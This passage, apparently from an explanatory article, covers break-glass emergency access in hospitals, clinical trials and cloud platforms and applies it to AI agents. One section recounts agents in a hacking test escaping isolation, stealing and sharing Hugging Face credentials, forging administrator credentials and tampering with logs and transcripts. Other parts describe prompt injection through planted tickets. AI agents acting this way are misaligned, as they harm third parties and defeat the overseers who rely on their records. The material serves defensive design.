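# Break-glass emergency access for AI agents: expiry, revocation and logs that resist silent deletion

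## What emergency access is and what AI agents change

Break-glass access is emergency access outside an organization's normal rules, allowed on condition that its use is recorded and later reviewed. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Anyone can break the pane, but the broken glass is evidence of the use, and whoever raised a false alarm will have to explain it. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* (Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to medical records. Many people want their health information kept private but would still want it opened if their life were in danger. A break-glass system gives specified people access when the situation meets the emergency criteria, and it records what information went to whom, and when, for patients and providers to see.

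With emergency access, an organization relaxes a rule now and holds the person who benefits accountable later. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a design for a medical card that patients carry, requires a justification from any clinician who overrides the normal controls, along with automatic logging and a review after the event. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes similar requirements for electronic health records, where the user must authenticate again and document a specific business reason, and compliance or security staff track each access.

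An organization that allows emergency access gives up some prevention, because it cannot foresee every emergency and refusing access at the wrong moment may do more harm than misuse would. It relies on deterrence and repair instead. Both fail if the access outlasts the emergency, because the exception then becomes the rule. They also fail if someone can delete the record unnoticed, because whoever used the access then faces no consequences.

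### Three situations that share the name

Sometimes the emergency is that an authorized person cannot log in. *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper by the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, a group formed by trade associations of medical-equipment makers, addresses cases where operators need a scanner or a hospital information system but the normal login is not working or they cannot complete it. The emergency credential (the password, key or token that grants break-glass access) must then work without the identity system that has failed.

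People also use the term for a human who overrules an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as databases, file systems or laboratory instruments, which plans and carries out a series of steps on somebody's behalf. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a gateway for such agents, a component outside the agent that its actions must pass through and that can refuse them. The gateway fails closed, meaning that it refuses an action if it cannot complete a check. A network outage could therefore block work that should go ahead, so in an outage the design lets certified human operators sign an emergency request under a separate policy. The gateway verifies the signature, carries out the change only if the emergency policy permits it, raises an alert and records the override permanently in its ledger.

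People can overrule an agent to different degrees. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user assumes direct control of the task. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for governing agents that act in the physical world, makes both configurable. It can also require human approval before every action or only in high-risk situations, and it allows inspection after the fact. It records every human intervention for audit.

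The remaining situation is an agent that itself receives emergency rights. Suppose an agent watches over a cloud service at night with permission only to read. The service goes down, the engineer on call does not answer, and a repair requires the right to restart a database. *Sovereign Execution Broker* rules this out by keeping break-glass credentials away from the agents, and its claim that the emergency path leaves the security proof intact rests on that exclusion. A designer who gives an agent such a credential cannot borrow the proof. (Whether an agent should ever hold one is a question about how requests and approvals work.)

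Some designs already give agents temporary extra rights outside emergencies. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory system in which a person can switch on two additional permissions for the agent, one to register sample plates and one to submit a single instrument run. Switching them off takes effect before the agent next changes anything.

### Credentials, rights and records

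Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may do what it asks to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the two because they fail in different ways. An agent can present a valid credential and still lack authority for the particular request. A model's decision to use a tool is therefore only a proposal, which some other component has to approve or refuse.

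An issuer is the service that creates credentials and can revoke them. A grant is the issuer's recorded decision to give a named party stated rights for a stated time. The party then presents a credential, very often a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Surapani and colleagues point out that with a fixed key of this kind, the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from an intruder who controls the agent's software. Passwords create the same problem for people. Latulipe and colleagues interviewed ten older patients, four of whom had let caregivers into their online health records, all by handing over their own passwords. A log of those visits would record the patient's name no matter who was at the keyboard.

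Some tokens work only if the holder proves it has a separate secret key. A copied token is useless without that key, but the proof does not show that the agent is using the token for an approved purpose.

Scope is the set of operations a credential allows and the objects it allows them on. Scopes are usually coarse. Permission to send email typically does not specify the recipient, the task or the person on whose behalf the agent is writing, so an agent can stay within its scope while doing something nobody asked for.

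A standing privilege is an access right that exists whether or not anyone needs it. The traditional emergency account, a powerful login that is always active, is an example. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) calls this arrangement fundamentally flawed and cites a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker used an account with that kind of elevated access. It proposes emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request temporary ones, with approval from several people and an immediate alert to the security team. The argument is persuasive where theft is the concern, since a thief who steals such an account can only request permissions. It is weaker where the identity system itself has failed, because the request needs an issuer and approvers, and they may be unavailable.

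An audit log records who received access, what they did with it and when. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges*, a survey of security in online health systems, describes it as a chronological record of every access and change, from which an administrator should be able to find out, for example, which patients' records a given user opened, which users opened a given patient's record, and which logins failed.

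Two tools from cryptography help protect such a record. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure, H, computes from data of any length. The same log entry *m* always produces the same fingerprint, H(*m*), but changing the time in the entry from 02:14 to 02:41 produces an entirely different one. If the procedure is sound, nobody can in practice find two entries that share a fingerprint. A reader who kept only the old fingerprint can therefore detect the edit.

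Anyone can compute a hash, so identifying the author of an entry requires a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the entry, usually from its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this value belongs to this entry and that the holder of the private key produced it. Signatures also protect tokens, since a service may accept any token that carries a valid signature from its issuer. Signing each entry does not make a missing entry detectable, so logs also need hash chains and Merkle trees.

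### Who might misuse the access or remove its record

The agent is the obvious threat, though it need not be hostile. Surapani and colleagues assume that language models are unreliable rather than malicious. An agent may misread its task. It may also fall for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or a support ticket and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agent then uses its real authority for someone else's purpose. An agent that handles emergencies is exposed to this because part of its job is to read reports of trouble, and an attacker can write one.

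An attacker who steals the agent's credential doesn't need to fool the agent. The attacker may intercept a token on the network, find it in a file published by mistake, or copy it from a compromised machine. Until the token expires or the issuer revokes it, the attacker's actions look like the agent's.

The administrator of the log is harder to guard against, because deleting entries can be part of the job. Administrators clear old records to save space and repair damaged files. The same permissions let them hide a favor or an embarrassing mistake, and an intruder who takes over an administrator's account gets those permissions too. The insider on Surapani and colleagues' list of adversaries hands out overly broad credentials, but the person who runs the log store matters at least as much when a record has to survive. Their review does list audit failure as a threat, meaning an action that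 nobody can trace back to a human sponsor, a policy, a scope and a decision.

These parties can also overlap. An agent that finds an administrator's key becomes a thief with the administrator's power over the log.

### What changes when the user is an agent

Organizations have long given credentials to programs. Surapani and colleagues contrast a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, with an agent, which chooses its tools as it goes, takes in material from untrusted sources and delegates parts of the work. These differences weaken several assumptions behind break-glass access.

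The most obvious change is speed. In ten minutes of emergency access, a person opens a few records or types a few commands, while an agent that makes five tool calls a second makes 3,000. A time limit that feels strict for a person can therefore be generous for an agent, and a reviewer who reads the log line by line the next morning may not finish it.

An orchestrating agent may start several copies or sub-agents, each for one part of the task, and these helpers may disappear within minutes while the effects of their work remain. Surapani and colleagues describe how a helper gets a partial description of the task and calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. A reviewer can then see from the log that somebody with valid access acted, but may be unable to tell on whose behalf. Helpers can also receive more authority than they need. A helper that summarizes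 documents doesn't need permission to change them, but it will have that permission if the orchestrator passes on its own credential.

Work can also continue after the session that started it ends. The laboratory system in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* has a Stop control that cancels the agent's current turn but does not interrupt an injection that the instrument already controls. Software agents leave similar things running, such as a scheduled job or a transfer that another service has accepted. According to *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, whether an interruption is effective depends partly on how the system handles actions in progress, so its designer has to choose whether it aborts at once, finishes the current step or undoes what it has done.

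AI agents affect the record most directly because their tools may reach the place where the log is kept. An agent with broad rights over a file system or database may be able to change or delete the audit log like any other file or table. Emergency rights tend to be broad, since nobody knows beforehand what the repair will need. In the laboratory design, the agent can neither delete records nor alter the history of its own tool calls. Such a restriction must be maintained, because the set of tools an agent can call may grow after the agent is approved, without anyone issuing a new grant.

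### Credentials in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had granted the agents emergency access. The incident is relevant because of what happened to credentials once many agents could use them.

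OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a login to an internal software server that many research workloads shared by design. Months before the break-in, agents were using this login to leave one another messages, which required no security flaw. On July 10 an agent found 14 credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the credentials where other agents could pick them up. Agents later shared credentials for Hugging Face's production systems in the same way, and a separate test run reused one of them. Because these credentials worked for anyone who held them, other agents could use what one agent had stolen.

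METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report lists roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data missed a small fraction of the activity.

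Revoking credentials gave limited protection. On July 5, after an earlier compromise of the same software server, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared login from new workloads. By July 8, agents had found another way through the rebuilt server to the internet. On July 19, agents in a separate run, using a different model, recovered signing-key material left behind by the earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential, which the server accepted. Revoking a stolen token does not prevent this, because anyone with the signing key can issue new credentials. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

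Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Hugging Face had already replaced two credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and this match helped to show that the two companies were investigating the same event. Hugging Face also ran AI models over a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed in hours what would usually take days, including which credentials the intruder had touched.

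The agents' own records were less secure. OpenAI writes that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming OpenAI's claims was outside its scope.

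## How hospitals, clinical trials and cloud platforms handle emergency access

Hospitals gave staff emergency access to records long before anyone considered it for AI agents. Suppose a nurse looks up a patient who is not on her ward. The record system shows her a warning, and to continue she must pick a reason from a list or type one before the record opens. The system logs her name, the patient, the time and the reason, so a reviewer can later check whether she had grounds. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes a system in which patients carry their own records. The clinician scans the patient's card and sees an option labeled "Break Glass".

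*Fact sheet 14*, Norwegian guidance on access control for the health sector, similarly requires staff who grant themselves access out of necessity to document why. Their employer must follow up each case as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from required procedure. In its checklist *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) tells all care providers to review their access logs systematically.

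In the United States, section 164.312 of the rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to have procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency (reproduced in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*). It also requires a unique name or number for each user, and mechanisms that record and examine activity. The section doesn't prescribe an override screen, define an emergency or specify when emergency access ends. Its closest provision to expiry is automatic logoff, which closes a session after a period of inactivity. This provision is "addressable", which means that an organization may document why it isn't appropriate and use an alternative.

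The HIPAA access standard covers software programs as well as people, so a hospital that deploys an agent has to give it access rights. Automatic logoff works for a doctor who walks away from a screen, but it would do little to limit an agent that keeps making calls, because the session is never inactive.

### Overrides in Norwegian hospitals

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006), the best-known measurement of hospital overrides, examined access logs from hospitals in Central Norway. Each user had an initial set of rights and could extend it temporarily through a step called actualization, which an administrator could review afterwards. In one month, users logged more than 295,000 actualizations and opened the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients that way. Of the 12,258 users, 43% used the mechanism at least once, and those who did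 averaged about 56 overrides each, or nearly two a day. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

These figures are 20 years old and cover one record system in one region. Newer measurements of record overrides are scarce, and later work still relies on the Norwegian figures, not always accurately. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* repeats them in rounded form and reports that 12,298 staff, about 45% of the users, opened records by override. In the original figures, the total number of users was close to 12,298, and about 5,300 of them used the override.

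Overrides on this scale are nearly impossible to review afterward. If reviewers spent one minute on each of the 295,000 overrides, the hospitals would need about 30 people working full time, and a minute is too short to find out whether a nurse had a reason to open a chart. At ten minutes each, checking one override in 20 would still occupy about 15 people. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian student report, simulated two scenarios and similarly concluded that a complete audit of the override log is unfeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent is a very large job.

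The stated reasons did not help much either. Røstad and Edsberg found that many were too uninformative to support an audit for misuse. Vague reasons are understandable when someone has to give one twice a day for access that is part of ordinary work, but they also make it harder to spot the rare person who is snooping, whose entry looks like everyone else's.

Frequent overrides usually mean that the normal rules are too narrow. Hospitals have had this problem with automated medicine cabinets, where an override lets a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent overrides. The causes it reports include confusion about which overrides the hospital permitted, insufficient training, and queues at the cabinet. Stricter checks on overrides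 would not shorten those queues. One remedy in the paper is to have doctors write prescriptions in time, so that nurses don't need the override. Another is to tie the override to a medical indication, which would also show administrators why nurses keep using it.

A hospital can also limit how much of a record an override opens. Muslim and Grégoire (2026) propose releasing only the parts relevant to the patient's measured condition in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, but they have tested this only in simulation.

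### Whether later review deters misuse

The case for break-glass access assumes that people behave better when they expect someone to check. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested part of this assumption at a large academic medical center. Between January and July 2018, the center's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating and had no permission to see. The center emailed 219 of them the same night, telling them that it had identified the access and that unauthorized access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email. Four of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The center disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warning worked before anyone was punished.

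The difference is very large, but the paper's title calls the trial nonrandomized while its text describes random selection. The paragraph on statistics describes an unrelated comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which probably comes from another paper. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring. The trial covered a single institution and concerned snooping in general rather than the use of an override.

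Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the first violation, so the email mainly stopped people from going back to a record they had already opened. The trial didn't test whether the prospect of review prevents a first violation, because everyone in it had already committed one. The timing of the repeat violations is a reason to review quickly, since more than a quarter happened within ten days and a monthly review would have come too late for many of those.

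The evidence on first violations is weaker. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed 303 employees of a large Taiwanese medical center. Those who thought sanctions were more certain or more severe were more likely to say they intended to follow the privacy policy. Stated intentions are a poor substitute for observing what employees do when a neighbor or a celebrity is admitted.

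### Sealed envelopes in clinical trials

In a blinded clinical trial, patients and often their doctors do not know who is receiving the drug and who the comparison treatment, because knowing could affect how they report or judge symptoms. A doctor may need to know in an emergency, so trials have a code-break procedure for revealing a patient's treatment before the trial ends. Traditionally, the trial's organizers sealed each patient's allocation in an envelope, which the doctor opened only if necessary.

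An advantage of this design was that opening an envelope revealed one patient's treatment and left the rest of the trial blinded. But the seal did not reliably show whether anyone had read the contents. Some researchers reportedly opened envelopes early, and others reportedly held them up to a light and read them through the paper. Some critics concluded that sealed envelopes were no longer acceptable, although some trials still used them in 2016. Modern trials usually keep the allocations in computer files.

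Trial allocations kept in envelopes could be read without leaving a trace by holding the envelope up to a light. Moving the allocations to a computer solves this only if every reader has to go through a program that records the request. If staff can open the underlying file directly, they can still read it unnoticed. Similarly, if an administrator can copy an emergency password from a configuration file, a log that records only official requests for the password will not show the copy.

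Expiry and revocation can stop further access, but they can't undo what someone has already learned. In a clinical trial, once a doctor breaks the code and learns which treatment a patient receives, closing the file doesn't restore the blinding.

### Permanent emergency accounts in the cloud

Cloud administrators worry more about locking themselves out than about snooping. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts for Entra ID, which many organizations use to manage logins to their cloud systems. Each account should have the Global Administrator role, which carries very broad powers. The accounts should exist only in the cloud, so that they still work if the organization's own login servers are down.

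Each emergency account needs a different kind of strong authentication from the one administrators use every day. If they normally approve logins in a phone app, the emergency account should use something like a FIDO2 security key, a small device that proves its identity cryptographically. Otherwise a fault in the phone app would lock administrators out of both their everyday and emergency accounts. Microsoft also tells organizations to exempt the emergency accounts from any policy that could block a login, such as one that accepts only company-managed devices. The credentials should be kept in fireproof safes in separate locations.

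The guidance requires that these credentials never expire and that the administrator role be permanently active, so that no one has to activate it first. *The Data Enclave Advantage* criticizes this kind of always-active emergency account, but Microsoft describes a lockout that explains the choice. Suppose an organization has no permanently active administrators. Each administrator can activate the role when needed, but activation requires approval, and nobody has chosen any approvers. The active administrators are the approvers by default, but there are none, so no one can approve an activation and the organization loses control of its own system.

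Emergency accounts rely on monitoring instead of expiry. Any login to one triggers Microsoft's sample alert, which has the highest severity and notifies other administrators by email or text message. After each alert, a review team preserves the logs and decides whether the login was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. The team then checks whether the person's actions matched the purpose.

The drills take place at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes. Staff log in with each emergency account, carry out an administrative task and confirm that the alert goes off. They also update the list of people who may use the accounts and change the combinations of the safes. Microsoft's workshop guide *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* also recommends replacing the credentials every 90 days, or immediately after a change of personnel.

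Replacing a credential on a schedule carries a different risk from letting it expire. If someone forgets to renew a credential that expires, the organization may discover during an outage that it has no way in. If someone forgets to replace a permanent one, the old credential keeps working, including for anyone who has stolen it. Microsoft accepts the risk of theft to avoid lockout. The exposure window, the longest time a lost or misused credential can still be used, is about 90 days if nobody reacts to the alert, and longer if the organization skips a replacement. Replacing the credential after every emergency would shorten it. This matters most for passwords and certificate files, which the person who used them may have copied, whereas a security key can go back in the safe.

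Microsoft advises against tying an emergency account to one person, because several administrators may need it. The log for a shared account records which account acted but not who was using it. The HIPAA rule avoids this problem by requiring a unique identifier for each user. Microsoft's guidance also allows individual emergency accounts and notes that they improve accountability. An organization that uses shared accounts needs a separate record of who opened the safe holding the credentials.

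### Break-glass access at Google

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes the company's break-glass mechanism. It bypasses the authorization system completely, so that engineers can repair that system if, for example, a bad update makes it refuse everyone. The chapter recommends monitoring every use of the mechanism, testing it regularly and restricting it to the team responsible for keeping the service running.

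Google normally doesn't trust a computer more for being on the company's network. The emergency mechanism for this access system works only from "panic rooms", which are specific locations with extra physical security. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the irony of relying on location in an emergency when the system was designed not to trust network location. The choice is still sensible because the rooms' physical security does not depend on the software that has failed.

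According to the chapter, when an engineer uses a narrow tool that does one thing, such as installing a particular configuration file, the log entry describes the whole action. Emergency access most needs review, but it often requires a general command line, and an entry saying that somebody opened one shows almost nothing about what they did there. Recording the commands is of limited help, because a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many of the tools that do it, and even a full transcript can be hard to follow.

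Barrett and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem. An engineer who has to undo a bad change might work through a closely monitored intermediate machine with no internet connection, where a colleague approves each command. Teams can review the past week's break-glass events at their regular meeting, where colleagues know the work well enough to notice if someone keeps opening a system they don't need. If engineers often use break-glass access for the same task, that is a sign the team needs a safer tool for it.

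Google also asks for reasons that software can check. For example, an employee who opens a customer's payment details can attach a support case number, and the software can verify that the case belongs to that customer. This would have helped in Norway, where reviewers had hundreds of thousands of entries and little useful explanation. It works less well in a new kind of emergency, when nobody has opened a ticket yet. The chapter also warns that without a culture of careful auditing, reviewers approve entries without examining them and break-glass use becomes routine, much as it did in the Norwegian hospitals.

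Barrett and colleagues also recommend temporary access, such as during an engineer's on-call shift or after a colleague approves it. This suits emergencies in which the engineer only lacks a permission. An organization probably needs a permanent route too, but should use it far less often.

Google is warier of special arrangements in the book's material on recovery from failures and attacks. It warns against accounts that bypass the system for revoking credentials, because an attacker who captured one could make revocation useless. It also notes that rarely used mechanisms are less likely to work when needed, and prefers to handle emergencies with the same machinery as normal operations. Microsoft's emergency accounts are special arrangements by design, though other administrators can still disable them. The quarterly drills partly address disuse by showing that the login works under normal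 conditions, but they don't show that it will work during a major network outage.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook lost access to much of its own infrastructure. According to Facebook (2021), the outage began in the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the network that connects its data centers. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a conference talk from Facebook's parent company Meta, traces the outage to commands issued during routine maintenance and says it lasted about six hours. Communications of the ACM reports that a bug in an audit tool was involved, and quotes a cybersecurity expert who found it alarming that such a tool could be a single point of failure.

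The outage also kept Facebook's engineers from reaching the data centers through either the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate connection meant for such situations. It disabled the system that translates internet names into addresses, which many of the engineers' internal tools for investigating outages depended on. Facebook sent people to the data centers, but physical security delayed their entry, and the equipment was hard to modify even by hand once they were inside.

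Facebook had the credentials it needed, but the same event cut off both its main and backup network routes. A valid emergency password is useless without a connection to the machine that accepts it. Microsoft's guidance addresses a small version of this problem by asking that any device needed for an emergency login have two network paths that would not fail for the same reason. Facebook's engineers could still go to the data centers in person, but the buildings' normal security slowed them down.

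### What carries over to AI agents

Much of this practice can apply to agents with little change. An agent can have its own identity instead of a shared one, and software can check the incident number it gives as a reason. Organizations can run drills more often with agents than with people, since agents don't need sleep. The Norwegian experience also applies, because an agent whose normal rights are too narrow for its normal work will need emergency access so often that no one can review its use properly.

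An agent's speed makes that problem worse. An agent making five tool calls a second fills a log with as many entries in 17 hours as the Norwegian hospitals recorded overrides in a month. If the program that looks for emergency logins runs every five minutes, the agent can also make 1,500 calls before anyone hears about the first. Texting an administrator is a reasonable response to a person at a keyboard, but an agent would need a limit that takes effect without waiting for someone to read the text.

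Professional sanctions do not carry over to AI agents. A nurse who snoops can lose her job and perhaps her license, and the hospital email worked on people who remembered receiving it and had something to lose. An agent has no career, and a warning affects its next session only if someone adds the warning to its instructions or changes its permissions. The organization can still hold people responsible, such as the manager who deployed the agent or the engineer who approved its request. That may make them more careful about what they allow, but it doesn't deter the agent while it is deciding which command to run.

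A reviewer also cannot rely on the agent to remember what happened. If an entry in a hospital log is unclear, the reviewer can ask the nurse, and perhaps a colleague on the same shift. People reported the misuse of trial envelopes, even though the envelopes themselves might show no sign of it. An agent's session may have ended by the time anyone has questions. A new session can only reconstruct events from the records it receives, so its explanation may sound plausible without being a recollection. The log therefore has to record details that a human witness could otherwise supply, including what the agent had read before it acted.

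The permanent emergency account is also a poor model for AI agents. Safes and panic rooms protect its credential because a person has to go to them to use it. An organization would have to store an agent's copy where software can reach it, and an intruder's software might reach it too. Agents have less need for a permanent account, too. People need one to repair the credential issuer when it fails, but an agent can stop and call a person. While the issuer is working, it can give the agent a temporary credential for the specific emergency, or refuse if the request is poorly justified.

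## How an emergency credential is requested, approved and limited

Before an issuer creates an emergency credential, someone has to determine who is asking, whether there is an emergency and how much access it calls for. These questions arise, for example, when the read-only agent needs to restart a database at night.

### The steps of a grant

In a hospital, a request for emergency access often begins when a nurse is refused access and chooses to override the refusal. For an AI agent, an alarm from a monitoring system that the agent cannot write to is a safer trigger. If the agent's own account of an outage were enough, an attacker could start the process by giving the agent a false support ticket.

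The issuer then establishes who is asking. An agent usually acts for somebody, so this involves two identities. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design that checks that the user's token is fresh and the agent's own identity is valid before it looks at any permissions. It then checks the user's group, the tool, the function and finally the values in the request, so a restart command that names the wrong database can pass every check but the last. An agent working alone at night may have no fresh user token, so its organization needs to decide beforehand on whose behalf it acts.

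A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any request, so the agent should have to support its reason with details that software can check, as Google asks of its staff. A failed health check and the name of the affected database would be enough.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines an approval as an explicit confirmation from a user or reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or expands an earlier grant. The night agent's existing grant covers reading, and an approval could add one restart. That approval would not let the agent send the database's contents to an outside repair firm, because permission to read data does not necessarily include permission to share it.

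Requiring several approvers protects against one careless or dishonest person but makes the request more likely to stall. If each engineer has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes, two particular engineers will both answer in time only 64% of the time. Asking four engineers and accepting approval from any two raises that to about 97%. This assumes that they answer independently, which is less realistic at night, when they may all be asleep.

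Once the approvals are in, the issuer records the grant and creates a credential no broader than the approvals allow. It should also notify someone other than the approvers, because they already know about the request.

### Credentials stored in advance and credentials created on demand

*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) describes the conventional method in four steps. An organization creates emergency accounts in advance, when it has time to think about what rights the accounts need. It distributes the login details in a form people can reach quickly, such as a printed page or a smart card. It monitors the accounts and cleans up after each use. Brucker and Petritsch object that such accounts take work to administer and that the login details can be lost or stolen.

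A credential created on demand cannot be stolen before the emergency, and the issuer can fit it to the problem. But creating it requires the issuer, the approvers and the network between them to all be working at that moment.

If the issuer is down, a stored credential still works as long as the system it opens can check it without the issuer. For example, a password that the database server checks itself will still work, but a stored account that logs in through the failed identity service will not. A temporary credential issued before the outage may also work until it expires, if the receiving service can verify the signature by itself, but the agent cannot get another one.

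The gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker* creates the credentials and carries out the changes, so an outage of the gateway blocks every change by every agent. The paper recommends running copies of the gateway in several data centers. Its emergency procedure for human operators helps when the gateway cannot reach the service that tracks revocations, but the gateway still has to check the operator's signed request. If the gateway has failed, operators need a stored credential that works without it.

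### Overrides in access-control theory

The usual models of access control either grant or deny a request. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, note that too little access can amount to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, gives the example of a user with a deadline who arrives early and can't print a proposal because a colleague has changed the printer settings. The administrator isn't in yet. Normally the user wouldn't be allowed to edit the settings, but in this case it would be reasonable.

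Povey distinguishes legitimate actions, which the rules allow, and dangerous actions, which they forbid, from questionable actions, which may be reasonable but need rights the user does not normally have. His "optimistic" approach permits questionable actions and has an administrator judge them later. To make this tolerable, he lets the system run such an action only if it has a certified compensating transaction, a procedure that returns the data to a valid state. The system must also authenticate the user, check that an administrator has authorized this user for the action, and write to an append-only log everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the action.

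Povey built a prototype for Solaris, a Unix operating system, that logs what a program does and can undo its changes to files. He considered the approach better suited to health care, where time matters, than to accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience. It assumes that users generally behave well and seldom need to take questionable actions. The first assumption fails for an agent manipulated by prompt injection, and the second for an agent whose normal rights are too narrow. A compensating transaction also cannot undo the reading of a confidential file.

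*How to securely break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) extends role-based access control (RBAC), a common model in which people get their rights from roles such as nurse or administrator. Besides "grant" and "deny", the system can answer "BTG" (break the glass), which tells the user that an override is available if it is justifiable. The main change is to the component that decides access requests, so existing applications need little alteration. The paper describes the system's introduction at a Portuguese health-care institution, where the law restricts genetic information to a small group of professionals. Those professionals asked for the override on the advice of the ethics committee.

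Brucker and Petritsch allow for degrees of emergency. They treat a policy as the set of behaviors it permits, and write *p* ⊑ *q* when policy *q* permits everything that *p* permits and possibly more. If *p*₀ is the regular policy, the emergency policies are

*L* = { *p* : *p*₀ ⊑ *p* and *p* ≠ *p*₀ }.

Each of these emergency levels can be switched on or off. When a request arrives, the system tries the active policies from strictest to most lenient, starting with the regular one, and stops at the first that permits the request. Users therefore keep all their normal rights when an emergency level is on.

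In their example, patients can normally update and delete only their own medical records. At the low emergency level, any user may also read any record, for instance to check a stranger's medication. That level carries two obligations. The system must log the access in detail, and the user must confirm the override after seeing what is forbidden, why, and what the risks are. If the system cannot fulfill an obligation, it must refuse the request, so a failure of the logging system would also block emergency access.

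Brucker and Petritsch intend the confirmation as an acceptance of responsibility for any misuse, so it is of little use for an agent. Their separate policy on who may activate an emergency level is more useful. An organization could let an agent act under a level that a person or an outside alarm has activated, without letting the agent activate one itself.

Emergencies can also call for fewer access rights, such as when an intruder is in the system and nobody should change anything. Brucker and Petritsch sketch this case, and Petritsch (2014) later developed a version of the model with rules that forbid access as well as permit it.

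### Limiting an override to the data the emergency needs

Brucker and Petritsch's example opens every patient's record to every user. The health-record framework by Muslim and Grégoire is much narrower. A doctor treating an unconscious patient submits a biometric identification of the patient and readings from medical devices, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, instead of requesting a particular document. The system uses the readings to identify the patient's emergency.

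A fixed table then links each emergency to the categories of record that matter for it. If *S* is the set of emergencies that the readings indicate and *E* is the set of links in the table, the permitted categories are

*L* = { *l* : (*s*, *l*) ∈ *E* for some *s* in *S* }.

Low blood oxygen might, for example, give the doctor access to records about lung disease but not to a psychiatric history. The system sends the request to an outside authority with a cryptographic hash of the readings. If the authority approves, it signs a temporary token that names the doctor, the patient and the permitted categories. The record system releases only episodes of care with a matching label, and it logs the use of the token. Patients' consent settings do not affect this decision, so a patient who has refused access cannot block it in an emergency.

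Muslim and Grégoire tested the system on synthetic records for six kinds of emergency. It released between 35 items (for low blood sugar) and 110 (for trauma) from a 500-item record, withholding 78.0% to 93.0% of the items. It released between 45 and 146 items from a 1,000-item record, withholding 85.4% to 95.5%.

These figures measure how much the filter removes, not whether a doctor would have needed any of it. Muslim and Grégoire write that the system keeps essential information, but they measured only the share released, on records whose labels came from the same table. If the table linked allergies to anaphylaxis but not to trauma, a surgeon would not learn that an injured patient is allergic to penicillin. If the readings did not match a known emergency, the system would release no records, although break-glass access exists in large part for unforeseen emergencies. The framework also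 assumes that the central record system is trustworthy. It withholds records through software rules, not encryption, so someone who controls that system could bypass them.

The same method could limit an agent's actions. An alarm that a database has stopped responding could give the agent permission to restart that database and do nothing else. Somebody would have to write the table, and would face the same difficulty of predicting what a repair will need.

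### The Distributed Trust Framework

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) presents the most detailed proposal for granting emergency access to agents, the Distributed Trust Framework, which is designed for consequential changes to cloud systems. An agent submits a proposed change and never relies on its own permissions. The framework turns the proposal into a structured record, several approvers examine it, and an issuer creates a credential for that change alone.

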